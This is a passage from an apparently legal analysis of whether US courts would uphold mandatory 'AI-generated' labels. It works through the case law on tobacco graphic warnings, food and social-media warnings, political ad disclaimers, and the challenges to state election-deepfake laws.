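Later in 2012 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the pictures the FDA had chosen. They included a dead body and a crying woman, and every warning carried the telephone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. A divided court ruled against the agency, as FDA's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2012) noted. The majority would not apply Zauderer review because the warnings did not correct any specific deceptive claim and the pictures were not purely factual. It reasoned that consumers could misread the pictures and that the agency mainly wanted to provoke an emotional response.

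The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The FDA said it wanted to reduce smoking, but the court found not "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would directly advance that aim.

According to a later Fifth Circuit opinion, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026), the D.C. Circuit's 2014 ruling on meat labels overruled only the first of those reasons. The objection to emotional pictures may therefore still have some force in the D.C. Circuit.

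The FDA prepared its 2020 rule with the earlier defeat in mind. It now claimed only that the warnings would help the public understand the risks, not that they would make people quit. A certified medical illustrator designed realistic pictures of particular conditions to accompany statements such as "Smoking causes cataracts, which can lead to blindness". The agency relied on the Surgeon General's findings for the medical claims.

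A trial judge in Texas still struck down the rule in December 2022. He thought a realistic picture was too open to interpretation to be purely factual. The heart disease warning, for instance, might lead someone to conclude that open-heart surgery is the most common treatment.

Smith reversed that decision, reasoning in four steps:

1. **The warnings are purely factual.** A factual statement is one that evidence could prove or disprove. Customers see each picture together with its text, so the judge should not have interpreted the pictures alone.
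2. **They are uncontroversial.** The companies did not seriously dispute the medical claims. A statement becomes controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is part of a live political dispute, and a company's dislike of it is not enough.
3. **They serve a legitimate interest.** Informing the public is sufficient, whether or not the warning corrects a deception.
4. **They are not unduly burdensome.** The companies keep enough space for their own message.

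Smith compared the pictures to a bankruptcy notice, which may frighten people but is still factual. He added that the pictures would pass even under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because they were meant literally. The companies had also criticized the FDA's studies of how well the warnings inform people. Smith thought those criticisms belonged in a separate challenge under administrative law, since Zauderer review requires only a reasonable connection between the warning and its purpose.

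The companies asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, arguing in R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) that it conflicted with decisions of the D.C. and Ninth Circuits. The Court declined on 25 November 2024, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. By declining, the Court did not endorse the ruling, so courts elsewhere can still follow the D.C. Circuit.

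A plain "AI-generated" notice would avoid most of this dispute, because it contains no picture and is unlikely to shock anyone. A state that required a symbol without words would have a weaker case. Smith reasoned that the text gives ambiguous pictures their meaning. Without text, a small robot in the corner of an advertisement could mean that AI made the picture, that AI chose the audience or that the product contains AI.

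### Why the pictures are still not on packs

The FDA won the First Amendment argument, but its rule did not take effect. The case went back to the Texas trial judge, who had not yet considered the companies' claims under administrative law, and he postponed the rule. On 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit agreed with him. Congress had listed nine warnings, and the FDA required eleven. The statute lets the agency "adjust" the text, but Judge Willett held that adjusting means changing something that already exists, and that the agency probably cannot use this power to add warnings.

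A federal judge in Georgia had already cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA failed to disclose important data during the public comment period. That judge thought the agency did have the power to change the number of warnings. The FDA has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

The agency would therefore have to overcome two separate obstacles to the rule. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts that packs will remain without pictures for the foreseeable future.

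In 2024, the FDA avoided having to prove that pictures reduce smoking because it said its goal was only to inform people. That limited goal weakened its case in 2026, when it argued that a postponement would harm the public. Willett replied that a rule that did not aim to change behaviour could wait, especially while the 1984 warnings remained on packs. Without a postponement, the companies would have to pay to redesign packs and printing systems, and they could not recover that money from the government if they eventually won. A state that defends an AI label only as useful information could face the same reply when it opposes a preliminary injunction.

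### When a label is too big

The notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres in *NIFLA* failed partly because it was unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court held that a disclosure must go no further than reasonably necessary, and Smith describes an undue burden as one out of proportion to the benefit. The burden includes cost and the risk that a warning will leave the company too little room to get its own message across.

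Smith thought tobacco companies would still have enough room, since they control 80 per cent of each advertisement and more than half of the pack's total surface. The Sixth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about warnings of the same size. It also noticed a tension in the companies' argument that the warnings would overwhelm their marketing but not reduce smoking.

San Francisco also tried to require a warning that filled 20 per cent of each advertisement for sugary drinks. The bordered warning would have said that drinks with added sugar contribute to "obesity, diabetes, and tooth decay" and named the city as the source. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer review and held that the city had not justified the burden on advertisers' speech. According to *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation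 as Amicus Curiae Supporting Appellees and Affirmance* (Andrews and Morgan, 2026), which supports food companies in a later case, the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

Brown and Broggi (2019) explain in *Ninth Circuit Narrowly Vindicates First Amendment in Bellwether Compelled Speech Case* that the judges agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Their firm represented the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the ordinance. Judge Morgan Christen and Chief Judge Sidney Thomas thought the city could not show that its warning was purely factual. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who later wrote the ruling on California's climate reports, would have limited the lenient test to false or misleading advertising. Judge Sandra Ikuta thought *NIFLA* called for heightened scrutiny.

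The two outcomes show that no fixed percentage separates a lawful label from an unlawful one. The FDA had evidence that people were not noticing the small warnings on packs, whereas San Francisco's evidence supported a smaller warning than the one it required. The government has to justify the size, so a legislature that picks one without testing a smaller one risks having the label struck down, even if the wording is unobjectionable.

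Twenty per cent of a standard billboard, 48 feet wide and 14 feet high, is about 134 square feet. An advertiser could fit a legible "AI-generated" label into a small part of that. A tobacco warning needs space for a picture and a sentence about disease, but an AI label does not seem to need as much. A judge could therefore accept the label an AI law requires but object to its required size, as happened with California's law on election deepfakes.

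Size is harder to measure in video. A notice that fills the screen for three seconds of a fifteen-second commercial also takes up a fifth of the airtime the advertiser paid for, while a line of text along the bottom for the full fifteen seconds leaves most of the picture clear. Audio has no separate space for a label, so every second of a spoken notice delays or displaces the advertiser's own words.

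### Warnings on social media and food

The tobacco rulings have encouraged states to try warnings on other products, but the states have had little success so far in the two cases most relevant to AI labels.

Colorado's social media law would have required platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to tell users under 18 how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The information had to be supported by peer-reviewed research or a state collection of resources. A platform could have complied by showing a pop-up notice when a user had spent an hour on it in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then at least every 30 minutes. The penalty would have been up to $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for each consumer.

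Colorado defended the notices as factual disclosures in a commercial relationship, since platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers. Judge William Martínez disagreed in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He applied the Bolger factors to the notices themselves and found that they were not advertisements, that they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and that platforms had no economic reason to publish them. He also thought a curated feed was closer to a newspaper's editorial page than to a shop. That distinguished the case from a Fifth Circuit decision on health warnings for pornographic websites, which had treated the sites' landing pages as mainly commercial.

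The law then failed strict scrutiny because Colorado could have informed young people itself. The same statute already required the state's education department to collect research and teaching materials on the subject. Platforms could choose their own words, but the constitutional problem was having to deliver the message at all. Since every platform had the same basic duty, Martínez could block the notice requirement as a whole. A blanket labelling rule for AI content on platforms would be open to a similar facial challenge.

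Supporters of Colorado's warning label law described social media much as public health officials describe tobacco. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, summarises a brief in which a bipartisan coalition of 18 attorneys general defended "fact-based notices" about products that are addictive for many users. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups replied that "cigarette-style" warnings for social media would be neither factual nor uncontroversial, according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). The Tenth Circuit will not settle the dispute in this appeal because Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) reports. Minnesota is defending a similar law, which puts mental health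 warnings on login pages, against the same trade association, NetChoice, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.

Texas Senate Bill 25 requires a warning on some food, which is not itself speech. The law covers foods that contain any of 44 ingredients, including certain dyes, bleached flour and some preservatives. The warning must state that the food contains an ingredient "not recommended for human consumption" by the relevant authority in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom. A manufacturer that omits it risks a penalty of $50,000 a day. A federal judge blocked the requirement on 11 February 2026, according to Covington's *Court Enjoins Texas SB 25 Food Label Warning Requirement* (2026).

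The judge accepted that public health was a substantial interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. FBT Gibbons' *Industry Victory Texas Food Additive Labeling Law Put on Ice* explains that Texas had not tried an advertising campaign of its own or shown that one would fail.

Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the case, *American Beverage Association v. Paxton*, was still pending in August 2026. The state relies heavily on Smith's tobacco ruling and says its warning is literally true, because each ingredient is one that at least one of the listed authorities does not recommend. Andrews and Morgan reply that a shopper will take it to mean that the food is poisonous and banned abroad. They add that nobody seriously doubts the link between smoking and cancer, whereas nutrition is hotly disputed in politics.

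They also point out a weakness in the tobacco ruling. Smith took part of his definition of "uncontroversial" from an earlier Fifth Circuit decision on social media, which the Supreme Court set aside in *Moody* a few months later. In the Texas appeal, the Fifth Circuit could decide whether the tobacco ruling applies to ordinary consumer products. If the ruling does apply, AI labels on advertisements would be easier to defend in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states the court covers.

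### Testing the analogy with AI labels

The argument from tobacco to AI is simple. Two appeals courts let the government require large, disturbing warnings on cigarettes, so courts should also accept a small, neutral label on AI-made content. The comparison of size and tone does favour the AI label. Unlike San Francisco's warning, it does not tell customers that the product will harm them. But the argument also assumes that AI-made content resembles cigarettes in the ways that made those warnings lawful, and it depends on four premises:

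- The product does proven physical harm.
- The product is not itself speech.
- The company that must carry the warning is advertising something for sale.
- The industry has a long record of deceiving the public.

**Physical harm** distinguishes tobacco from AI-generated content, but a state can require an advertising label without showing such harm. Philip Zauderer's clients stood to lose only money, and so does a traveller who books a room because of a fake sea view. The lack of physical harm matters more if a state wants a large label. Smith weighed the burden on tobacco companies against the benefit of reducing serious disease, and telling shoppers that a sunset is synthetic has no comparable benefit. It is often hard to identify any harm from art or personal pictures. A convincing fake of a candidate could damage an election, but that would be a reason to regulate deceptive election content,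 not to rely on the tobacco cases.

The premise that **the product is not speech** mostly holds for advertisements. People buy cigarettes to smoke and shampoo to wash their hair, and the words and pictures around the product help to sell it. If AI makes the picture in a shampoo advertisement, the product is still shampoo. In a film, a song or a satirical video, the AI-made material may be what the audience came for. A label inside the work then changes what its maker wanted to say, which was the problem in *Riley*. Charging for the work does not make it commercial speech, just as selling newspapers and novels does not make them commercial speech.

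The premise of the tobacco warning cases that transfers best to AI labels is that the speaker is an advertiser. New York's label for synthetic performers applies to advertisers, just as cigarette warnings do. That premise doesn't hold for a campaign volunteer who posts an AI-made video about a tax proposal, or a parent who uses AI to put a dragon in a birthday photograph, because neither is proposing a sale. An illustrator might have to label an advertisement for a toothpaste brand but not a picture in her own graphic novel.

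The tobacco companies' decades-long record of deception was central to the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and AI-made advertising has no comparable record. The companies that would have to label their advertisements, such as hotel chains and shampoo brands, are usually not the people who have used deepfakes to deceive. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a state could defend a label without such a record by relying on its interest in informing buyers. In a court that applies the lenient test only to labels that prevent deception, the state would have to show that the advertisements themselves are likely to mislead.

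## Political ad disclaimers and the election deepfake rulings

American campaign advertisements must usually include a "paid for by" notice. Supporters of AI labels ask why requiring a few more words about how the images were made should be harder to justify. Courts usually uphold "paid for by" notices even though political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, but only some of their reasons apply to AI labels.

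### Why courts accept "paid for by" notices

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to campaign finance rules that Congress had tightened after Watergate, the Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates and their supporters could spend but upheld a duty to report who had contributed. Because publicity can expose donors to harassment, the Court applied exacting scrutiny to the reporting duty, a test that requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. The duty passed because it helps voters predict whose interests a candidate will serve, discourages corruption, and gives the government records it can use to catch people who exceed the contribution limits.

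*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) dealt with words inside an advertisement, rather than reports to the government as in *Buckley*. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit, had made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for president, and wanted to promote it on television. Federal law required each commercial to name the group responsible, both aloud and in text that stayed on screen for at least four seconds, and to say that no candidate had authorised it. The group complained that the spoken notice would take up four seconds of each commercial, two of which were only ten seconds long.

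Eight of the nine justices upheld the notice. They reasoned that it did not cap campaign spending or stop anyone from speaking, and that it kept viewers from assuming a candidate or party had paid for the commercial. In the same judgment, the Court allowed corporations to spend their own money on elections and described disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to broader limits on speech.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the test harder to pass. California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, supposedly to help catch fraud, but the attorney general's office seldom used the lists in its investigations. Six justices struck the rule down, holding that a compelled disclosure must be narrowly tailored to the interest it serves, though it need not be the least restrictive means. A state now has to show why it needs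 the information from everyone the rule covers, given any less intrusive alternatives. The six did not agree that exacting scrutiny is always demanding enough. Three applied it, Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch saw no need to choose because the rule failed under both.

### Where identification duties have failed

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some copies were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required a name and address on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the Supreme Court held that a speaker's identity is "no different from other components of the document's content", so an author may leave it out. The Court rejected Ohio's argument that the name would inform voters, because the name of a private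 person unknown to readers does little to help them judge her leaflet. It distinguished *Buckley* because a report of money spent reveals less about a person than a signature on a controversial leaflet does.

*Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) concerned a Maryland law that imposed duties on publishers. Adopted after Russian agents tried to influence the 2016 election, the law required large websites, including newspaper sites, to publish who had bought each political advertisement and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, upheld an order protecting them. The websites were only carrying other people's political speech and could avoid the duties by refusing political advertisements, as Google did in Maryland. The court held that the law would fail even exacting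 scrutiny, partly because the Russian campaign had relied heavily on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover.

A state law requiring news sites to label AI-generated political ads would face the same objection. The law would have a better chance of being upheld if it instead required the campaign that buys the ad to label it.

### Whether "made with AI" resembles "paid for by"

Political ad disclaimers and AI labels are both short statements of fact, and neither stops a campaign from publishing what it likes. An AI label is less intrusive in one respect, because it does not expose a donor or an author to reprisals.

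The argument for extending exacting scrutiny to AI labels relies mainly on the confusion the justices mentioned in *Citizens United*. A viewer who took Citizens United's commercial for a candidate's own would be wrong about who was speaking. A viewer who hears a candidate's cloned voice makes a similar mistake, which a label can correct. If a political committee runs an advertisement in which a synthetic version of a senator reads out a social media post she really wrote, the "Paid for by" line identifies who funded it, but viewers need an AI label to know that she never recorded the reading.

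The argument against applying *Buckley*'s test to AI labels is that the test grew out of rules about money. Two of the Court's reasons in *Buckley*, preventing corruption and enforcing contribution limits, have nothing to do with AI. The third was informing voters, but the Court meant information about who supports a candidate. If any useful fact were enough, a state could make campaigns disclose their speechwriters, stock footage and paid actors. The Court rejected a similar argument about charity appeals in *Riley*. An AI label can also do more damage to the message than "paid for by", which may make viewers suspicious of the sponsor. Viewers who see "made with AI" may dismiss the whole advertisement as false, even if everything it says about a candidate's voting record is accurate.

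The comparison between AI labels and political ad disclaimers works best for a paid advertisement that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened, because voters learn something from the label about the source of the words. It works badly for an AI-made sunset behind a candidate's slogan, where nobody is mistaken about who is speaking, and for satire that nobody paid to distribute. Even if a court accepted exacting scrutiny as the standard for AI labels, the narrow tailoring required since 2021 would probably rule out a mandatory label on the sunset.

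### California's ban on deceptive election content

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk shared the video, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in an advertisement like this should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839), and Kohls sued the same day, according to Judge John Mendez's October 2024 order in the case.

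AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing "materially deceptive" election content knowingly and with malice. The term meant digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered:

- candidates shown saying or doing something they had not said or done, if this was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects;
- elections officials and elected officials shown in the same way, if this was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result; and
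- voting machines, ballots and polling places, on the same condition about confidence in the result.

The ban began 120 days before an election and, except for depictions of candidates, continued for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

Parody was lawful only with a label saying that the media had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. Candidates could also publish fakes of themselves if they labelled them. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. A label that size would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's video.

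#### The October 2024 injunction

Mendez granted a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out election content and distinguished true content from false. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. People could answer a fake with their own speech, and the victims could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

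Mendez treated the parody label as compelled non-commercial speech. California argued for exacting scrutiny, but he found that the label would fail that test too, because at the required size it would drown out the joke. He wrote, however, that narrowly tailored labelling requirements could pass, and he listed labelling among the alternatives to a ban.

Mendez also left one labeling requirement in force, a spoken notice at the beginning and end of audio-only recordings and every two minutes in between. He accepted that this might be compelled speech but found it reasonable on its face and not unduly burdensome. He relied on the factors in *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny to Alaska's campaign disclosure rules.

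#### The August 2025 judgment

By the time Mendez gave final judgment on 29 August 2025, the Babylon Bee and another satirist, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he again applied strict scrutiny and found more wrong with the law than he had the year before. He considered AB 2839 discriminatory by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He also found it too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

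California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for anyone to correct them. The challengers' expert said that correction already works at scale, citing the chatbot Grok and X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts. Strict scrutiny required California to show that such alternatives would fail, and Mendez thought it had not.

He also rejected the comparison with campaign finance disclosure, reasoning that any compelled words intrude on satirists' creative work and that compelled transparency triggers strict scrutiny even in campaign finance. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is doubtful. Mendez supported it with *NIFLA*, *Riley* and *X Corp.*, none of which concerned campaign disclosure, while the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* applied exacting scrutiny, a milder test, to a notice inside a political commercial. A judge could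 agree that the Bee need not label its satire and still apply exacting scrutiny to a political committee.

California offered to drop the rule on text size and keep the label. Mendez refused because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on serious fakes meant to deceive. He similarly rejected the audio notice because it applied to candidates who portrayed themselves. A state that wants its label requirement to survive in court must therefore avoid applying it only to the content least likely to do harm. The final injunction covers all of AB 2839 but protects only the people who sued.

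### Why AB 2655 fell under Section 230

A companion law, AB 2655, would have required platforms, near an election, to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. X and the video site Rumble challenged it alongside Kohls and the Bee, and Mendez ruled for them on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Mendez relied on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provides and overrides conflicting state laws. Deciding whether to keep or remove a user's post is a publisher's decision, and AB 2655 would have held platforms responsible for it. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when a statute settles a case, and The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reports that Mendez did not address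 the free speech arguments against AB 2655.

Platforms could raise the same Section 230 defence against a state law that makes them label users' posts, and might win without a court deciding whether the label is compelled speech. The defence would not have helped Kohls, who made his own video. Congress could also amend Section 230, but it cannot change what the First Amendment requires.

California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 brief, the challengers defend the Section 230 ruling and also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The Ninth Circuit could therefore decide the First Amendment question that Mendez avoided, though it does not appear to have ruled yet. The page's arguments about the appeal concern AB 2655, not AB 2839.

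### Challenges in other states

More than half of the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (cited in The Washington Times, 2026). Few of these laws have been fully tested in court.

| Law | What it does | Label exception | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election content | For parody and for candidates' fakes of themselves | Permanent injunction for the people who sued |
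| California AB 2655 | Makes platforms remove reported deepfakes | Not the basis of the ruling | Struck down under Section 230; on appeal |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive election media | For any media with the prescribed disclaimer | Permanent injunction; settled in May 2026 |
| Montana's 2025 law | Bans AI-made attack advertisements near an election | For advertisements with the prescribed disclaimer | Preliminary injunction for the people who sued |
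| Minnesota's 2023 law | Makes it a crime to spread election deepfakes | None | No injunction; X's suit continues |
| New Mexico House Bill 182 | Requires a disclaimer on covered advertisements | Not needed, since the law requires the label directly | The Bee sued in August 2026 |

#### Hawaii

The Bee sued over Hawaii's Act 191 together with Dawn O'Brien, a resident who wanted to post AI-made pictures of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". The law made it an offence to distribute deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. A disclaimer removed the liability, but it had to be as large as the largest text, and anyone who had altered existing footage also had to direct viewers to the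 original.

Judge Shanlyn Park of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the act down on 30 January 2026 in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Like Mendez, she accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found that the state had less restrictive options. Experts on both sides agreed that people with better media skills are more likely to spot a deepfake. The state's expert objected only that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban, and Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The state's lawyer also conceded that the act covered a private message seen by only one person.

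Park held that the disclaimer would alter the plaintiffs' message, so the exception for labeled content did not make the ban constitutional. Her order bars the officials in the case from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, unlike Mendez's narrower injunction. Hawaii agreed to settle in May 2026, according to *The Babylon Bee victorious in lawsuit challenging anti-free speech law in Hawaii*, an account by the Bee's lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom.

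#### Montana

The Montana case involved more conventional campaigning. Dan Bartel's political committee mailed voters AI-made pictures criticising legislators' records. One showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to attack support for a higher fuel tax, and others showed candidates with pride flags. *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says candidates and their allies complained to the state. In the 60 days before an election, Montana's law bans AI-made advertisements that aim to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, unless they carry a disclaimer.

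In August 2026, just before a court hearing, the state's campaign regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026). But on 16 September Judge Susan Watters found that Bartel still had legitimate reasons to fear enforcement, given the complaints and the regulator's actions during the primary (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Her injunction let the committee run its planned advertisements for the general election.

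The ruling extends the challengers' success beyond comedians. "Paid for by" rules cover political committees that advertise to voters, so the case for exacting scrutiny is stronger here than in the Bee's cases. Watters still thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

#### Minnesota

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election to influence the result or harm a candidate's reputation, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Elon Musk’s X sues Minnesota over law to criminalize sharing election-related deepfakes* (2025). The law does not exempt labeled deepfakes. It has nonetheless survived court challenges longer than laws with that exemption, mainly because judges have not ruled on the central First Amendment question.

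The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, a preliminary injunction in January 2025. Kohls was not a suitable challenger because he already labelled his videos as parody, and Franson had waited more than a year to sue. The order also describes the incidents behind such laws. In Slovakia, for instance, one fake recording had a candidate promising to raise the price of beer, and a later one, released days before the election, had him claiming to have rigged the vote.

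X sued separately in April 2025. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the court put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls and Franson appealed, but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim for lack of standing, ruling that X did not face a real enough risk of harm to bring it. The law punishes people who share deepfakes with a particular intent, and X had described itself as indifferent to its users' motives, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since amended its complaint, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss it, again for lack of standing, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

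### Bans with a label exception and laws that only require a label

The laws that lost on free speech grounds in California, Hawaii and Montana all banned certain content but exempted some or all speakers who added a disclaimer. A label-only law lets everyone publish and penalises only a missing label. This difference matters in court for several reasons, though someone willing to add the disclaimer may not notice it.

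The justices in *Citizens United* were persuaded by the point that a disclaimer stops nobody from speaking, but a state cannot easily use that point to defend a ban. AB 2839 did stop people from speaking, because it made a non-humorous fake of a rival candidate unlawful, even with a label, if the fake met the act's conditions.

Bans also tend to define what they cover by its likely harm, which made California's and Hawaii's standards vague. A law that only requires labels can use a more neutral trigger, such as a realistic depiction of a candidate saying something they never said, whether flattering or damaging. That would remove the viewpoint problem and much of the vagueness, but the law would still single out election content, so a challenger could ask for strict scrutiny.

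Hawaii's law exposed speakers to prosecution and to lawsuits by voters' organisations, which discourage speech more than a modest fine that only a regulator can collect.

None of the rulings described here decides whether a label-only law for political advertisements is constitutional. Mendez remarked in 2024 that a narrow labelling rule might pass, which is encouraging for states, but the remark was not necessary to his decision, and his later reasoning about compelled transparency suggests the opposite. The Bee's suit against New Mexico could answer the question more directly, because House Bill 182 requires a disclaimer instead of offering one as a way to avoid a ban.

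Much of New Mexico's law might survive even if the Bee wins. The Bee's argument that the notice spoils its jokes, which both Mendez and Park accepted, does not help a campaign that wants voters to believe its fake is real. If the court rules only on the Bee's own situation, New Mexico could keep requiring the notice from candidates and political committees. More of the law would be at risk if the court held that every compelled statement in political speech is subject to strict scrutiny.

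### Lies that a state may still punish

California argued that AB 2839 targeted deliberate falsehoods and that such falsehoods deserve no protection. The main obstacle to this argument was *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, claimed at a public meeting to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the armed forces. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime.

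Six justices voted for that result but disagreed about why. Four of them held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. They thought the government could expose impostors by publishing a list of medal holders, and noted that people had already ridiculed Alvarez for his claim. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a more moderate test and suggested that a narrower law aimed at lies that cause specific harm might survive. Even Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, warned that letting the state decide what is true can be dangerous in some fields. Mendez quoted that warning and applied it to politics.

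A state therefore cannot ban a deepfake merely because it is false, or because the person who made it knew that. It can punish lies that fall within older and narrower categories:

- **Defamation.** A candidate can sue over a fake that makes a damaging false claim about them, if the person responsible knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- **Fraud.** A state can punish someone who uses a cloned voice to trick supporters into sending money.
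- **Impersonating officials.** The justices in *Alvarez* accepted that governments may prohibit people from posing as government officers.
- **Lies about how to vote.** In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

AB 2839 went beyond defamation and fraud law because it applied even if no one was harmed by the lie or relied on it. It also let almost anyone who saw a fake sue over it, whereas only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation.

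Lies about voting procedures are the most promising target for a new election law. The state sets election dates and polling places, so a court can check the facts without judging a political argument. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The challengers to Act 191 offered that law as an alternative. Mendez likewise suggested that California could limit AB 2839 to such facts. He cited Volokh, who thinks restricting lies about election procedures raises fewer problems than restricting lies about candidates.

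The line between a lie about voting procedure and a political opinion is not always clear. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A call that gave the wrong election date would be a lie about procedure. Advice to stay at home is an opinion, and the lie is about who is giving it, so a rule against impersonation may fit better than a rule against false voting information. Neither rule needs to mention AI, and a label would not necessarily cure the deception, since a recording that gives the wrong election date can still cause people to miss the vote even if it ends by saying that AI produced the voice.

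## Evidence that labels work, and how much of it a court needs

A state must say what its label is for and, under the stricter legal tests, show that the label works. Researchers have now tested AI labels on tens of thousands of people. They have good evidence that people learn from a label where a picture came from, but weaker evidence that labels stop people from sharing or relying on fakes. A voter who knows that a recording is AI-made may still act on what is said in it, and a court may want to know how often that happens.

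### What the state says the label is for

States can defend an AI label with at least five interests, and each suits some laws better than others.

| Interest | Where it fits best | What a challenger would say |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deception | Realistic images, video and audio that people could take for a record of something real | Most AI-made content deceives no one |
| Informing buyers | Advertisements and products | The label may reveal nothing about the product |
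| Protecting elections | Fakes of candidates and officials, and lies about how to vote | Defamation law, fraud law and other people's replies burden less speech |
| Protecting performers' work | Synthetic performers in advertisements | The label helps actors only if it puts advertisers off using AI |
| Satisfying curiosity | Any AI-made content | Curiosity alone is not a good enough reason to compel speech |

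Curiosity is the easiest of these interests to prove but the least useful in court. The leading case concerns rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. The FDA approved it in 1993 and did not require a label on milk from treated cows, which neither consumers nor scientists can distinguish from other milk. Vermont began requiring a label in 1994. Manufacturers could comply by, for example, putting a blue dot on the package, with a sign in the shop explaining it.

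Dairy manufacturers sued, and two of the three Second Circuit judges ruled for them in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont relied on strong consumer interest and the public's "right to know", and had not claimed in court that health or safety concerns lay behind the law. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and held that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to compel even an accurate statement. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could make farmers disclose which grain their cows ate or how old the animals were at slaughter. Shoppers who cared about the hormone could buy from producers who volunteered the information.

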